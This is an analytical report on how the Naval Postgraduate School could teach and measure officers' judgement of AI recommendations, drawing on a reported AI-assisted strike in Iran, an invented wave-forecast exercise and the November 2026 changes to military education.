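In the war that began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, whose Maven system helped forces choose and strike targets in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

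Both accounts could be true. A program can work as intended and still recommend the wrong building if its information is old. An officer therefore needs to ask both whether the software is reliable and when someone last confirmed what the building is used for.

Speed makes such questions harder to ask. Maven helped forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Spending one hour independently checking each of 1,000 targets would take 125 people, each working one eight-hour shift. That is a lot of trained staff, but a large military could provide them, so targets can still be checked in a fast campaign. Until the findings are public, it is unclear how much checking took place in this case and whether automation bias contributed.

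### An exercise with a wave forecast

An instructor could teach this kind of questioning with very little equipment. Suppose small boats can't launch safely in waves higher than 2.5 metres, and an AI model forecasts wave height a day ahead. Students compare its forecasts with the simplest baseline, which assumes that tomorrow's waves will be the same height as today's. The results below are invented and are in metres. The waves were 1.2 metres high on the day before the test.

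| Day | Model's forecast | Baseline | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Before seeing the model's forecasts, the students should write down how they would decide whether to launch and what result would make them trust the model.

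A weak answer compares only the average errors. Over eight days, the model's errors add up to 2.0 metres, an average of 0.25 metres a day, and the baseline's add up to 4.9 metres, an average of 0.61. The model's average error is 59% smaller, so the model appears much better.

A good answer starts from the decision the forecast has to support. Waves exceeded the limit on days 5 and 6, and the model predicted safe conditions on both, so relying on it would have sent boats out in dangerous seas twice. The baseline also missed day 5, but it gave a correct warning on day 6 and a false alarm on day 7. Relying on it would have meant one dangerous launch and one needless cancellation. A dangerous launch is surely worse than a cancelled one, so the baseline was the better guide to launching boats over these eight days.

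Some students will notice that the model could still give a useful warning, because cancelling launches whenever it forecast more than 2 metres would have caught both dangerous days without a false alarm. But they chose that limit after seeing the results, so they have to test it on new data. In a good answer, students also point out that two dangerous days are far too few to judge either method, and ask for several winters of records.

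This exercise needs a laptop at most. The DGX GB300 would become useful if students next trained several versions of the model to test whether adding more storms to the data fixed the problem.

### The November 2026 changes to officer education

On 9 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of military education at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. He issued 33 directives and declared them effective immediately (Fletcher, 2026, *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'*). They don't appear to apply directly to NPS.

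The overhaul covers the senior service colleges and the intermediate-level schools below them, according to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Orders Sweeping Overhaul of Military Education to Refocus on Combat Lethality* (2026), which draws on the department's release. The U.S. Code defines the senior schools as four war colleges, and NPS isn't one of them. The intermediate schools are broadly the services' command and staff colleges. The overhaul followed a review that Hegseth ordered in March with *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Our Senior Service Colleges* (2026). That review also focused on the senior colleges.

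The changes could still reach some NPS students through joint professional military education, a set of courses on strategy and planning across the services. The Naval War College teaches the courses in Monterey, and 60 of the 181 NPS graduates in March 2026 had completed them. If the college replaces seminar grades with the war games and comprehensive exams that Hegseth wants, NPS students in the courses may have to take those too.

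NPS is also subject to an earlier review by the Navy itself. In July 2025 the U.S. Navy (2025) planned a board to review naval education and listed the president of NPS among those who would carry out the resulting requirements. The Navy could make similar changes through this review.

Two of the changes would matter a good deal if they spread to NPS. New civilian faculty at the colleges will get three-year contracts instead of tenure. NPS relies on civilian scientists, and AI researchers with better-paid offers elsewhere might be reluctant to accept those terms. *Hegseth's War on Thinking* (2026), an anonymous commentary and a weak source, reports that Hegseth also said long theses would no longer be the main final project at the war colleges. That change would matter at NPS because much of the research planned for the DGX GB300 would come from theses.

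The wider dispute is about what officers should learn. Pollock (2026), in *The military needs strategic thinkers, not just operators*, argues that the changes neglect the main purpose of military education, which is to teach officers how to deter conflict and turn military power into lasting political advantage. This is close to Rondeau's view of the school's mission. In an essay on CIMSEC's *Education* page, Robert Rubel, a retired Naval War College professor, agreed with Hegseth that students need more war games. But he wants officers to explore ideas in the games, and he objects to using them to weed people out under pressure. His objection also applies to teaching about AI, because a student who fears a bad mark for a slow decision has a reason to accept the computer's answer.

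### How the school could measure results

Trenton Hancock, the school's chief information officer, expects the machine to help people learn faster and make better decisions. The school has not announced how it will measure either improvement, and counting students or GPU-hours would measure only how much people used the machine.

The most direct way to measure a course's effect would be to test students before and after it on AI recommendations with planted errors. Suppose a student judges 40 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Before the course, the student accepts four of the wrong ones and rejects three of the 30 right ones, for seven mistakes. Afterwards, the student accepts only two wrong ones but rejects 12 right ones, for 14 mistakes. The student now relies on AI less but uses it worse, unless accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one. The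 school would have to report both wrong recommendations accepted and right ones rejected to show whether students had improved.

The school could test whether the course caused any change by randomly assigning students to take it this term or next, then testing both groups between the two terms. It should repeat the test a year after graduation, when officers in busy jobs may have dropped the habits they learned in class.

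Later job performance is closer to what the Navy cares about, but it is harder to interpret. Graduates may win more promotions simply because the Navy sends promising officers to Monterey. It would be fairer to compare them with officers who were selected for the school but could not attend. Supervisors could also record specific events, such as an officer finding a fault in a system or overruling advice that turned out to be correct.

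War games are another way to observe how officers make decisions. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Introduces Joint Warfighter Evaluation Pilot for Future Flag Officers* describes a trial in which officers eligible for promotion to admiral play through difficult scenarios, and the Navy uses the results to help judge their fitness. NPS could run a gentler version to teach its students, with an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong.

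The school could publish how many student projects it starts and how many the fleet still uses two years later. If the fleet still used three out of 50, the success rate would be 6%, but a list of only those three would look much more impressive. The count would measure the usefulness of the research more than the students' judgement, and it could push students to promote tools that don't work very well. The school could correct for this by also counting the times a command rejected or withdrew an AI system because of a student's tests.
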